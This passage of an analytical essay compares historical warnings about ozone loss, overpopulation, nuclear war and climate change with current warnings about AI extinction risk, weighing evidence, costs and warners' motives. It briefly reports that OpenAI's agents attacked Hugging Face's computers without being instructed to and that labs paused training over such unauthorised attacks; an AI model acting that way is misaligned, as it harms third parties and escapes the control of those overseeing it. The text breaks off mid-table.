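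The third study, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), surveyed a live audience. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He gave a 13-minute talk, then discussed objections with the physicist Greg Kestin and took questions. Soares and Kestin surveyed the audience before and after the event, and 89 of the roughly 180 people present completed both surveys. They estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, if companies went on developing it largely unimpeded.

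The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%. This sounds like a big change, but people chose from seven ranges, and the median could not rise by less than one whole range. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people did not change their answer at all. Those who knew least about the subject changed most:

| Knowledge of the arguments beforehand | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
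|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The table omits the one person who had heard nothing beforehand. The result for experts comes from only two people, so it means very little. The difference between newcomers and well-informed people is clearer, but it may be because newcomers had more to learn or because they were readier to go along with a confident speaker.

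The survey had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of Soares's arguments from the effect of being asked the same question twice within about an hour, or of wanting to agree with him. The audience was also far from typical. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median answer of 5% to a similar question that left out the condition about unimpeded companies. This audience's answer before the talk was ten times as high. Before the event, 93% of the audience already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, which left even less room for opinion to change on that question than there had been on the freeze in 1983.

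Still, Soares's talk could be more persuasive than *The Day After* because it argued about how likely a catastrophe was, which many of his listeners had probably never considered in detail. The film showed what a nuclear war would be like, which most viewers already thought they knew. Soares and Kestin did not survey the listeners again, so it is unknown whether he changed their views for longer than an evening. The attention that *The Day After* drew to nuclear war faded within weeks.

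## What did acting on the warnings achieve, and what did it cost?

The worth of a warning depends on what people do about it, and surveys of film audiences measure only attention and opinion. The warning about the chemicals used in spray cans and refrigerators had the best result.

### The ozone layer

Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs most of the ultraviolet light that causes sunburn, skin cancer and cataracts. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) would destroy some of it. CFCs react with almost nothing near the ground, so they drift upwards intact until ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms. Each atom then goes through two reactions:

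Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine comes out unchanged and can start again, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

For a decade nobody could confirm the warning. CIRES's *Today is World Ozone Day* (2026) recounts that early ground measurements showed natural ups and downs but no clear loss. Estimates of the eventual loss also kept changing. The US National Academy of Sciences put it at about 7% in 1976, 16.5% in 1979 and only 2 to 4% in 1984. A year later, Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station had fallen by more than a third. Nobody had predicted this "ozone hole". It forms because chlorine also reacts on the surfaces of icy clouds, which the earlier models had left out. Molina and Rowland were right about chlorine, but the forecasts based on their work had underestimated the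 loss.

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, before they knew for certain that CFCs had caused the hole. The best proof came from an American research aircraft's flights into the hole that August and September, which showed that ozone dropped sharply where chlorine monoxide (the ClO above) rose. Scientists announced the first results two weeks after the signing. The original treaty only required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. In 1990, when governments had the evidence and substitutes were being developed, they agreed to phase out CFCs completely.

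Scientists have calculated what would have happened to the ozone layer without regulation, whereas most people who say that a warning prevented a disaster cannot show what would have happened otherwise. Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer ...?*, modelled an unregulated world in which production of ozone-destroying chemicals grew by 3% a year. The simulated world had lost 17% of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065, which left a global average of about 110 Dobson units (100 units equal a layer of pure ozone one millimetre thick). NOAA (2026), the American ocean and weather agency, reports a reading of 105 over the South Pole on 17 October, the lowest of this year's season. Without the treaty, the whole planet would therefore have averaged about as little ozone as the South Pole now has on its worst day. Richard Stolarski, one of the modellers,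 told NASA Earth Observatory that he had not expected the treaty to work so well.

This calculation depends on CFC production growing 3% a year, to twelve times the 1980 level by 2065. It is hard to believe that governments would have allowed that while their citizens got sunburned within minutes of going outdoors. The United States had already banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. The treaty's achievement is therefore the damage avoided by acting in 1987 rather than later, which is smaller than the model's figures. It is still large, because the main CFCs stay in the air for 50 to 100 years and the damage would have lasted for generations after a late ban.

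Recovery is slow for the same reason. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) co-sponsors an official ozone assessment every four years. According to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, the 2022 edition expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The full 2026 edition is due at the end of the year. The size of the hole in a single year is weak evidence of the trend. The 2025 hole was one of the smallest in decades (WMO, 2026), and the 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years. Scientists at NOAA and NASA attribute the 2026 hole's size to unusually strong polar winds. Paul Newman, a longtime leader of NASA's ozone research, estimates that it could have been up to 3.5 million square kilometres larger if chlorine and bromine had still been at their 2000 levels.

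### What the ozone treaty cost

A 1997 report for the Canadian government, *Global Benefits and Costs of the Montreal Protocol*, estimated that replacing ozone-depleting chemicals would cost $235 billion worldwide up to 2060. It also estimated that doing so would avoid $459 billion in damage to fisheries, crops and materials, not counting the skin cancers prevented. Some of the cost fell on people who could not easily afford it. Anupam Jena and colleagues found that patients' average payment per asthma inhaler prescription rose from about $14 in 2004 to $25 after the United States banned CFC inhalers at the end of 2008. Rich countries also pay into a fund that helps poorer ones switch. In November 2026 governments agreed on $695 million for the next three years, nearly half of it unspent money from earlier years, according to the treaty's Ozone Secretariat.

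The substitutes, hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), do not deplete ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases, so in 2016 governments amended the treaty to cut them as well. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that the amendment will avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. The treaty's negotiators had exempted chemicals that factories use up in making other products, assuming that only 0.5% would leak. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) shows that these leaks are now delaying the recovery. If they continue at today's level, full recovery will come about seven years later, around 2073, according to the University of Bristol's *Industrial chemicals delay recovery of the ozone layer*.

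### Forced sterilisation in India

The worst harm came from governments that acted on warnings of overpopulation. In *The Population Bomb*, Ehrlich discussed an Indian minister's proposal to sterilise every man with three or more children. He thought the United States should have offered helicopters, vehicles and surgical instruments, and called the idea "coercion in a good cause".

India had run a family planning programme since 1952, long before Ehrlich's book. In June 1975 the prime minister, Indira Gandhi, declared a state of emergency and suspended civil liberties. Her son Sanjay, who held no government office, made sterilisation one of his causes. Officials gave teachers and other public employees quotas of people to bring in, and withheld pay, licences or rations from those who failed to comply. In some places the police rounded men up. Doctors performed about 2.7 million sterilisations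 in 1975–76 and 8.3 million in 1976–77, almost twice that year's target. The Shah Commission, which later investigated the emergency, recorded 1,774 deaths linked to the operations and 548 complaints about the sterilisation of unmarried people.

The historian Matthew Connelly documents foreign involvement in this in *Fatal Misconception* (2008). During the bad harvests of 1965 and 1966, President Johnson released American wheat to India in small amounts while pressing its government to do more to reduce births. The World Bank and the UN's population fund later helped pay for India's programme. Robert McNamara, the bank's president, visited at the height of the campaign and praised the government's political will.

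But Indians ran the campaign, not foreigners, and it fell mostly on the poor. Sanjay Gandhi was building a political following, local officials wanted promotion, and the emergency had silenced the courts and newspapers that might have stopped them. Arguments about overpopulation gave Gandhi and the officials a respectable reason and helped bring in some of the money. It is impossible to say how far they would have gone without either.

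The campaign did little to achieve its stated purpose. Indian women had about 5.2 children each in 1971, 4.5 in 1981 and 3.6 in 1991, so family size fell faster in the 1980s than in the 1970s, when the emergency took place. Voters removed Mrs Gandhi in March 1977, and the number of sterilisations dropped to under a million the following year. Many Indians had come to distrust family planning altogether.

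### China's one-child policy

China's leaders announced a limit of one child for most couples in 1980 and kept it, with many exceptions, until the end of 2015. In 1983, during the harshest campaign, doctors carried out about 21 million sterilisations and 14 million abortions. Many of the women had no real choice. Parents who wanted their one child to be a son also aborted female fetuses, and by the mid-2000s about 120 boys were born for every 100 girls.

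The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh, in *Just One Child* (2008), traces part of the reasoning behind China's one-child policy to *The Limits to Growth*. Song Jian, a missile control specialist, visited Europe in 1978 and met a Dutch mathematician whose work on controlling populations drew on the Club of Rome's ideas. Song and his colleagues then calculated that China would have more than four billion people by 2080 if women kept having three children each, and they recommended one child per couple. Their equations treated births as something for the state to correct, as an engineer corrects a missile's path. Few Chinese social scientists had the computers or the standing to challenge them.

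Greenhalgh shows how a foreign scenario became a Chinese plan, but Song may have mattered less than her account suggests. Senior officials were already urging couples to stop at one child in 1979, before his projections reached the national press. Deng Xiaoping had promised a large rise in income per person by 2000, and fewer births would make that target easier to reach.

Researchers disagree about how much China's one-child policy reduced births. Chinese officials have credited birth control with preventing 400 million births. Martin Whyte, Wang Feng and Yong Cai reject that figure in *Challenging Myths about China's One-Child Policy* (2015), pointing out that up to three-quarters of the fall in fertility since 1970 came before the policy. Fertility had dropped from 5.8 children per woman in 1970 to about 2.8 in 1979. Thailand's fertility fell from a similar level to about two children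 per woman by 1990 without a one-child rule. The demographer Daniel Goodkind replied in 2017 with an estimate, based on comparable countries, that China's birth restrictions since 1970 had reduced its population by 360 to 520 million.

Goodkind has a point that the 1970s campaign was itself coercive, so the fall in fertility before 1980 was not all voluntary. But the later evidence favours his critics. When the government allowed two children from 2016, births rose for one year and then fell to about half their earlier number by 2023. Whatever effect the policy had in the 1980s, by its last years most couples did not want the additional children it prohibited.

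### Who can take credit for arms control?

Nobody can test how the Cold War would have gone without its treaties, so we don't know how much they helped to prevent nuclear war, but some smaller effects are clear. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the air, in space and under water. The carbon-14 that their tests had added to the air began to decline, and children took in less radioactive strontium. But the three countries moved their tests underground and went on developing weapons. About three-quarters of the world's roughly 2,000 nuclear tests have been underground.

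Protesters probably deserve part of the credit for that treaty. In *The Struggle Against the Bomb*, the historian Lawrence Wittner uses government papers to show that President Eisenhower and his advisers privately worried about world opinion when they suspended tests in 1958. But Kennedy had other reasons to sign in 1963, above all the Cuban missile crisis.

The protesters of the 1980s got less of what they asked for. Around a million people marched in New York in June 1982 for a nuclear freeze, but they didn't get one. Huge crowds in Western Europe opposed the new American missiles in 1983, but the missiles arrived on schedule. Jeffrey Knopf, a political scientist, argues in *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998) that public pressure helped bring American governments to the negotiating table. That claim is more modest and easier to believe, since a president can open talks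 to calm the public without intending to concede anything.

Nuclear arsenals shrank from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000 now. Treaties account for only some of this reduction. The American stockpile had peaked in 1967 and fallen by about a quarter before any treaty required cuts. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush withdrew thousands of short-range weapons on his own authority, and Gorbachev reciprocated. The end of the Cold War made both the treaties and the unilateral cuts possible. The remaining warheads are still more than enough for the 4,400-weapon war in the worst famine scenario.

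The treaties' most distinctive contribution was inspection. Under the 1987 missile treaty, American and Soviet inspectors began visiting each other's sites in July 1988 and counting what they found. The 1972 ban on biological weapons did not provide for inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after signing. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Critics of arms control had feared that cuts would tempt an enemy to attack. No attack came, but peaceful years are weak evidence against this fear, for the same reasons that they are weak evidence against the warnings.

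### Why the remedies turned out so differently

| | Ozone treaty | Coercive population control | Nuclear arms control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the mechanism tested? | Yes, in the laboratory and the air | No, it rested on forecasts of births and harvests | Yes for the weapons, no for the chance of war |
| What did the remedy restrict? | A list of chemicals | The families of hundreds of millions of people | Particular tests and weapons |
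| Was there a substitute? | Other chemicals | Voluntary contraception, schooling for girls | Underground tests, other weapons |
| Could people reverse it? | Yes | Mostly not | Yes, and governments have |

Testing the mechanism of ozone loss helped, but governments signed the ozone treaty before the testing was complete. They could act early because the first step was small and they could tighten or relax it as evidence came in. They could not adjust a sterilisation in the same way when better evidence about harvests arrived. India and China could also have used gentler methods that had worked elsewhere, so even someone who fully accepted Ehrlich's forecast did not need to accept his remedy.

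It also mattered who bore the burden. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and they could sell the replacements, while Indian villagers were offered a small payment or threatened. Cheating on the ozone treaty can also be detected in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again. Others traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. But monitoring still has gaps, and governments could not agree on new stations at their November meeting, even though measurements of another gas, HFC-23, still do not match what countries report.

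The remedies now proposed for AI differ on the same points. Outside testing is narrow and easy to stop, and it could supply measurements of misalignment, the kind of evidence that ozone scientists waited eleven years for. But it prevents harm only if someone has the power to act on a bad result. Governments could be given the power to block risky training case by case, but officials would have to tell risky training from safe, and nobody has a test for this as good as a chlorine measurement. A general pause would restrict far more. It would give up benefits along with dangers, because a weaker AI system can't do everything a stronger one can, whereas a refrigerator still works with a different gas. Governments could lift the pause later, but that wouldn't help a patient who had died waiting for a drug that AI would have found sooner. A pause would also need inspection across borders, or countries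 could secretly break it, as happened with the ban on biological weapons. Testing is worthwhile even to someone who thinks extinction very unlikely, but a pause makes sense only to someone who thinks the danger is fairly high and that the time would be put to use.

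## Who issued the warnings, and what did they stand to gain?

Many of the people who want limits on AI run or work for the companies that build it. Critics find this suspicious, because warning that a product could kill everybody also advertises how powerful it is. Few of the people who gave the earlier warnings had so much money at stake, but the first people to warn about nuclear weapons had also built them.

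### The physicists after 1945

On 1 June 1945 a committee advised the American government to drop the atomic bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning. When the news reached the bomb project's laboratory in Chicago, the physicist James Franck gathered six colleagues, including Szilard, to write a reply. In *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), they told the secretary of war that they did "not presume to speak authoritatively" on national and international policy, but felt they had to speak because they knew of a danger that most people had never heard of. They feared that a surprise attack would start an arms race and wanted the government to demonstrate the bomb on uninhabited land first.

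The 1945 Franck Report also predicted that other countries might have nuclear bombs within ten years, according to the Nuclear Museum (*The Franck Report*, 2017). The Soviet Union tested one after four years, though General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had thought it might need twenty.

The physicists' expertise was less useful for deciding what to do. Four other leading scientists on the project, including Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, knew as much physics as Franck but gave the opposite advice. Days later, they told the government that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war. Franck's group was right that an arms race was coming, but the Soviet Union already had spies inside the project, so a demonstration might not have prevented it.

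Eugene Rabinowitch, who wrote most of the report, founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* with the physicist Hyman Goldsmith in December 1945. Other scientists formed a lobby in Washington. They wanted international control of atomic energy and the defeat of a bill that would have given the army a large say over nuclear research and threatened scientists with up to ten years in prison for breaches of secrecy. They had an obvious professional interest in the second aim. Congress put civilians in charge in 1946, but the talks on international control failed. Some scientists' opinions later damaged their careers. Oppenheimer, for instance, lost his security clearance in 1954, partly because he had opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb.

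### Ehrlich and the climate scientists

Ehrlich studied butterflies, which gave him a sound grasp of how populations grow but no special knowledge of plant breeding or of why couples have fewer children. That grasp may be why his population totals were close. He gained fame, and his book sold about two million copies. Neither his field nor his royalties explain his mistake very well. William Paddock, a plant scientist, made much the same mistake. Both men worked from public food statistics, and Ehrlich was sure enough of his views to bet his own money on metal prices.

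Climate scientists mostly work at universities and public laboratories. People who distrust them say alarming results bring in grants. The prospect of a grant could influence which subjects they study, but it cannot change the temperatures that thousands of weather stations and ships record. A better answer to the charge comes from scientists whose employer would have preferred a different result.

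### What Exxon's scientists projected

Exxon began serious research on carbon dioxide in the late 1970s and fitted a supertanker with instruments to measure the gas in the air and the sea. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) collected every available global warming projection recorded by the company's scientists between 1977 and 2003. It took the curves from internal documents and journal articles and applied much the same temperature and forcing tests as those used on the 17 projections described earlier.

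| | Exxon's projections | The 17 other projections |
|---|---|---|
| Share consistent with observations | 63–83%, depending on the test | 59% (temperature), 82% (forcing) |
| Average skill score (1 is perfect) | 0.67–0.75 | 0.69 |

On average, Exxon's scientists projected 0.20°C of warming per decade, give or take 0.04°C. They also rejected the prediction of a coming ice age. Their results closely matched those of other researchers, partly because some of the projections in Exxon's files came from outside models. But the company's scientists had ample reason to look for flaws in those models, and they reached the same answer.

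Supran said in the Potsdam Institute's *New study in 'Science' puts a number on what Exxon knew* (2023) that in public Exxon exaggerated the uncertainties, criticised climate models and promoted the story of global cooling. Exxon's chief executive, Lee Raymond, told an audience in Beijing in 1997 that the Earth was cooler than it had been twenty years earlier. Exxon denies that it misled anyone, and its scientists did publish some of their research in journals, but that does not excuse public statements that contradicted the research.

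Supran and colleagues have interests too. The Rockefeller Family Fund, which helped pay for their study, had publicly condemned Exxon and decided to sell its shares in the company. This is a reason to check the figures, which other researchers can do because the documents and temperature records are public.

### The warnings from inside the AI companies

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that AI might soon automate AI research, and that AI could then advance faster than people's ability to understand or control it. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down or mention extinction.

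The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces a count of signatures by company from that evening:

| Company | Signatures | Employees | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

Anthropic's employees signed at about five times the rate of Google's, based on rough staff numbers from LinkedIn. They may have seen more worrying evidence, but it is equally possible that worried people choose to work there, or that signing was easy when their chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also signed. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories withheld their names, according to a copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026).

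When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, he wrote on X that AI developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade", and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." He said that executives and senior researchers use milder words with the press than in private. If so, they are playing down a danger, as Exxon's managers did, although they admit to far more of it than Exxon did.

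Two researchers who stayed at Anthropic backed a colleague who had resigned, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*. Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks wrote that the most senior employees were the most concerned.

Four days after Coxon's post, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower progress. He cited the speed at which AI was helping to build its successors, and an incident in which OpenAI's agents had attacked the computers of another company, Hugging Face, without being instructed to. His plan had three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, and then talks with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

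On 30 November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing and limit how fast AI can be used to improve AI. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and that the government could block training or releases. Amodei still opposes a pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable.

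### Advertising and rules against rivals

Serazio (2026), a professor of communication, argues in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* that the warnings serve as advertising, though he accepts that the risks may be real and the warners sincere. He says that investors who have spent hundreds of billions of dollars need to believe the technology is extraordinarily powerful, and that the warnings help to persuade them, "intentional or not", presumably because a machine that could end civilisation could also do routine office work.

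Lennard (2026) argues in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that what the executives believe hardly matters. She thinks talk of extinction conveniently draws attention away from harms such as polluting data centres, just as opposition to the centres is growing. Hoes and Gilardi found in their experiments that such talk did not consistently distract readers, but they did not measure what companies are held accountable for, which also concerns Lennard. She mentions in passing that AI stocks had fallen during the latest round of warnings. Share prices fall for many reasons, but the fall is some evidence against the view that the warnings were meant to raise them.

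David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, told the companies in September that if they feared superintelligence, they could simply agree not to build it. According to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), he accused them of wanting an exemption from competition law "so you can form a cartel". He later called Amodei's November proposals "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes the rules to suit itself. He argued that only big companies could absorb the fixed costs.

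The arithmetic supports him. If an outside audit cost $10 million, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.02% of that revenue on it, while a start-up with $20 million would spend half. Lawmakers could exempt small developers, but as VandeHei and Allen point out, safety campaigners also worry about small models that anyone can download and alter. Anthropic has commercial reasons to want restrictions on some rivals. The programmer Willison (2026) noted that it had not signed an open letter supporting open AI models and had called for a crackdown on "distillation", which means training a cheaper model on the answers of a better one. Anthropic denies ever advocating a ban on downloadable models.

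In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) adds that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. A limit on the pace of development might well preserve that lead. But if AI is accelerating its own development, the leader also has the most to lose from a limit, because without one it might pull so far ahead that nobody could catch it. Amodei wrote that companies could slow down together without giving up commercial advantage, so his proposal does not involve much sacrifice.

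Sacks is a technology investor, and investors in start-ups would gain from lighter rules. Anyone who dismissed Amodei's argument because of his financial interest would have to dismiss Sacks's for the same reason.

### The replies

Some of the people issuing warnings have no AI company to promote. Yoshua Bengio has worked mainly at a university. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely, as Ball recounts in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. Hinton has called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable". The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, wants a ban on superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. Anyone trying to sell superintelligence would have little reason to want such a ban. Academics and campaigners do have to think about their reputations and donors, but these are much weaker incentives than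 a stake in a company worth more than a trillion dollars.

Others gave up shares or risked losing them. Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He still has a stake in OpenAI, which he criticised at least as harshly as Anthropic. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to promise not to criticise it, though he expected this to cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. (OpenAI later let him keep them.) These are good reasons to think both men meant what they said.

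The companies' own sacrifices are harder to judge. Amodei writes that Anthropic has given up revenue many times, and it recently delayed training its next model by six weeks. OpenAI and Anthropic also took steps to pause training while they investigated their models' unauthorised attacks. But Nolan reports that on 28 August OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one.

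VandeHei and Allen reply that most companies have historically fought limits on what they sell, as Exxon did. The exceptions don't favour either side. DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, came out for international limits in 1986, when it had a good chance of selling the substitutes. Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette company, backed a 2009 law that put tobacco under federal regulation, and smaller rivals complained that the law would lock in the company's lead. Both companies could expect to profit from the rules they supported, but the harms were also real, since CFCs were destroying the ozone layer and cigarettes were killing people.

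### What a motive can show

People's motives affect how strongly their warnings count as evidence, because that depends on how much more likely they would be to give the warning if the danger were real than if it were not. Imagine a listener who thinks there is a 5% chance that a danger is real. A chief executive warns her about it, and she thinks he would do so with 90% probability if it were real and 60% if it weren't, because the warning also helps his business. Her estimate should rise only to about 7%. If a retired professor with no shares would give the same warning with 60% probability if the danger were real and 10% if it weren't, his warning alone should raise her estimate from 5% to 24%.

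If the chief executive would give the warning whether or not it were true, a listener who puts the risk of extinction at 5% should leave that estimate unchanged, not lower it. Proof that every AI executive was advertising would therefore remove one reason to believe the warnings, but it would not be evidence that AI is safe. Sincere warnings can also be wrong, as Paul Ehrlich's predictions of mass famine from overpopulation were.

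Agreement among insiders is also weaker evidence than their number suggests. People who expect AI to become enormously powerful are more likely to join an AI company, and Amodei says many recruits chose Anthropic for its responsible practices. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, thinks Coxon and Hubinger acted in good faith but that working in the industry makes people less reliable judges of it. He objects that nobody asked how Hubinger had arrived at his number. He also points out that when CNN asked Coxon how extinction might happen, Coxon cited the Hugging Face attack, which anyone could have read about. Insiders can know more than outsiders about what an unreleased model does in tests, but that doesn't give them the same advantage in judging whether governments would notice an escaped system in time, or whether anyone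 would survive it.

| Warners | Relevant knowledge | Possible gain | Who could check the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franck and colleagues | Built the bomb, but were not diplomats | Research free of army control | Very few people until the war ended |
| Ehrlich | Ecology, not farming | Fame and book sales | Anyone, from food statistics |
| Climate scientists | Physics of the atmosphere | Research grants | Anyone, from public measurements |
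| AI company leaders and staff | Build and test the systems | Higher share prices, helpful rules | Mainly the companies and a few evaluators |

AI compares worst with climate change in the last column. VandeHei and Allen report that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believe their most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely. The public can't examine those models. Outside evaluators with access could help, though Sacks has questioned the independence of METR, the group Amodei gave as an example. With global warming, people with opposite interests could work from the same measurements, so the case for it never depended on trusting Exxon or the scientists Exxon attacked.

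## Why have scholars called these warnings apocalyptic, and what does that show?

People who gain nothing from a warning can still be repeating an old story. Historians and literary scholars call some warnings about nuclear war, pesticides, overpopulation and global warming apocalyptic because they have found parts of the plot of the Bible's Book of Revelation in them. In Revelation, signs appear, fire and plague destroy the wicked world, and the faithful live on in a new one. Secular versions usually leave out the happy ending. *The End of the World As We Know It* (2012) says that in these versions ignorance, technology or chance destroys the world and nobody is redeemed. Some critics go further than the scholars and treat the resemblance as a reason to disbelieve the warnings.

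### Nuclear fear

The historian Paul Boyer, in *By the bomb's early light*, used newspapers, sermons, songs, cartoons and opinion polls to study how Americans reacted to the atomic bomb in its first years. He devotes one part to the movement for world government and another to the atomic scientists who became political campaigners. Both groups offered the public a choice between two futures. The Nation's *Atom Bomb* (1945), published on 18 August, nine days after the bombing of Nagasaki, had already stated that choice in its subtitle, "One World or None". A group of scientists, generals and commentators then used the same words as the title of a book, which Time's *World War III Preview* called a "calm, hair-raising warning of swiftly approaching disaster".

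Boyer later studied popular books on biblical prophecy. Christianity Today's *If The Rapture Occurs, This Magazine Will Be Blank* summarises his finding that Christians in nearly every age have fitted their own times into the prophecies. He also found that after 1945 prophecy teachers added the bomb and the Soviet Union to their interpretations. These teachers already believed in the prophesied ending and looked for a weapon that could bring it about. The physicists' warnings deserve more weight, even where the two groups used similar words, because the physicists started from the weapon itself.

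For his book *Nuclear Fear* (1988), the historian of science Spencer Weart studied films, comic books, pulp magazines, advertisements and news reports. According to Crease's *Nuclear fear revisited*, Weart found that stories of nuclear disaster repeat the plots of much older tales, in which a magician or alchemist probes nature's secrets and releases a power he cannot control. In the nuclear stories, a modern scientist takes the magician's place. Weart also found hopeful images, which misled people just as badly. People trusted in healing rays long before there was good evidence for them, visiting radioactive spas and having everything from feet to babies X-rayed.

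In *Images that shape the nuclear debate*, a review of Weart's book in The Christian Science Monitor, Gail Russell objected that he said much about the images that opponents of nuclear power used and little about their arguments. She wrote that the opponents might still be pointing to real problems, and that only facts could settle whether they were. Weart was mostly discussing reactors there, and he agreed that the danger of nuclear war was real. In a passage quoted in North Coast Journal's *The Rise of Nuclear Fear*, he wrote that after Hiroshima doomsday was "no longer just a religious or science-fiction myth".

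### Environmental writing

In a 1996 essay, the rhetoric scholars Jimmie Killingsworth and Jacqueline Palmer traced apocalyptic storytelling from Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962), a book about pesticides, through *The Population Bomb* and *The Limits to Growth* to global warming. Carson opened with a fable about an American town where the birds stop singing and animals and people die. In a passage that Anthroposphere reprints, she wrote that "the people had done it themselves," not witchcraft or an enemy, so the fable has a sin and a punishment, though no god.

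According to *Industrial Apocalyptic* (Peeples, Bsumek and colleagues, 2014), Killingsworth and Palmer called apocalyptic stories a standard feature of environmental argument. They found a weaker version in the response to global warming, where people can still limit the harm by changing how they live. Other scholars draw the same distinction between a "tragic" apocalypse, in which fate decides the ending, and a "comic" one, in which people have made a mistake and can correct it. This resembles the difference between an unconditional prediction and a conditional warning.

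Industry has told apocalyptic stories too. The chemical company Monsanto answered Carson with *The Desolate Year*, about a country without pesticides. Peeples and colleagues found an American coal advertisement warning that environmental rules could put tens of thousands of people out of work and triple the price of electricity. It ended with "Keep the lights on." Coal's share of the country's electricity has since fallen from nearly half to less than a fifth, mostly because natural gas became cheap, and the price of electricity has not tripled. Anyone who distrusts apocalyptic stories should also distrust those about regulation.

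Hulme (2008), in *The conquering of climate*, compared the fear of global warming with two earlier European fears. Until about 1800, people often took extreme weather as God's judgement. After a great storm in 1703, England held a national day of fasting, and Isaac Newton took part. Victorian settlers feared that the tropics would ruin their health and morals. Hulme then collected statements about global warming by scientists, politicians and journalists, and found words such as "catastrophe" and "extinction", talk of tipping points, and plans to control the climate through worldwide government or engineering. He also showed that the physics alone does not produce the fear. Svante Arrhenius, who calculated the warming effect of carbon dioxide around 1900, expected it to bring better climates and bigger harvests.

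Hulme expects today's fear to dissolve as culture changes, as he thinks the earlier ones did, but his own cases don't fully support this. In the summer of 1783, a volcanic eruption in Iceland spread a strange dry fog over Europe, and some people in England fell to their knees because they thought the Day of Judgement had come. The fog was in fact dangerous, and researchers have since estimated that about 20,000 more people than usual died in England. Europeans in the tropics also died of malaria and yellow fever, and Hulme himself partly credits medicine with ending that fear, so a fear can fade because someone has dealt with the danger.

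Hulme (2009) wrote in *New Scientist* that he believed human influence on the climate was real, and that by "myths" he meant stories that carry deeper assumptions, not falsehoods.

### Three passages compared

These studies suggest four features to look for in a warning: a near deadline, a choice between two futures, a call for worldwide authority, and a call for conversion (a change of heart). Three short passages show how far the AI warnings share these features.

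Ehrlich began *The Population Bomb* with "The battle to feed all of humanity is over." He forecast famine in the 1970s and wrote that without population control, growing more food would bring only a "stay of execution." He wanted the United States to use incentives and penalties at home, then compulsion if they failed, and to put pressure on other countries.

Schell returned to the choice between extinction and disarmament in the last paragraph of *The Fate of the Earth*. He wrote that people would one day make this choice, and "it is hard to believe that it will not be soon". They would either sink into a "final coma" or wake up to their peril.

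Yudkowsky and Soares's main claim in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) is that everyone on Earth will die if any group builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and with anything like the present understanding of AI.

| Feature | Ehrlich | Schell | Yudkowsky and Soares |
|---|---|---|---|
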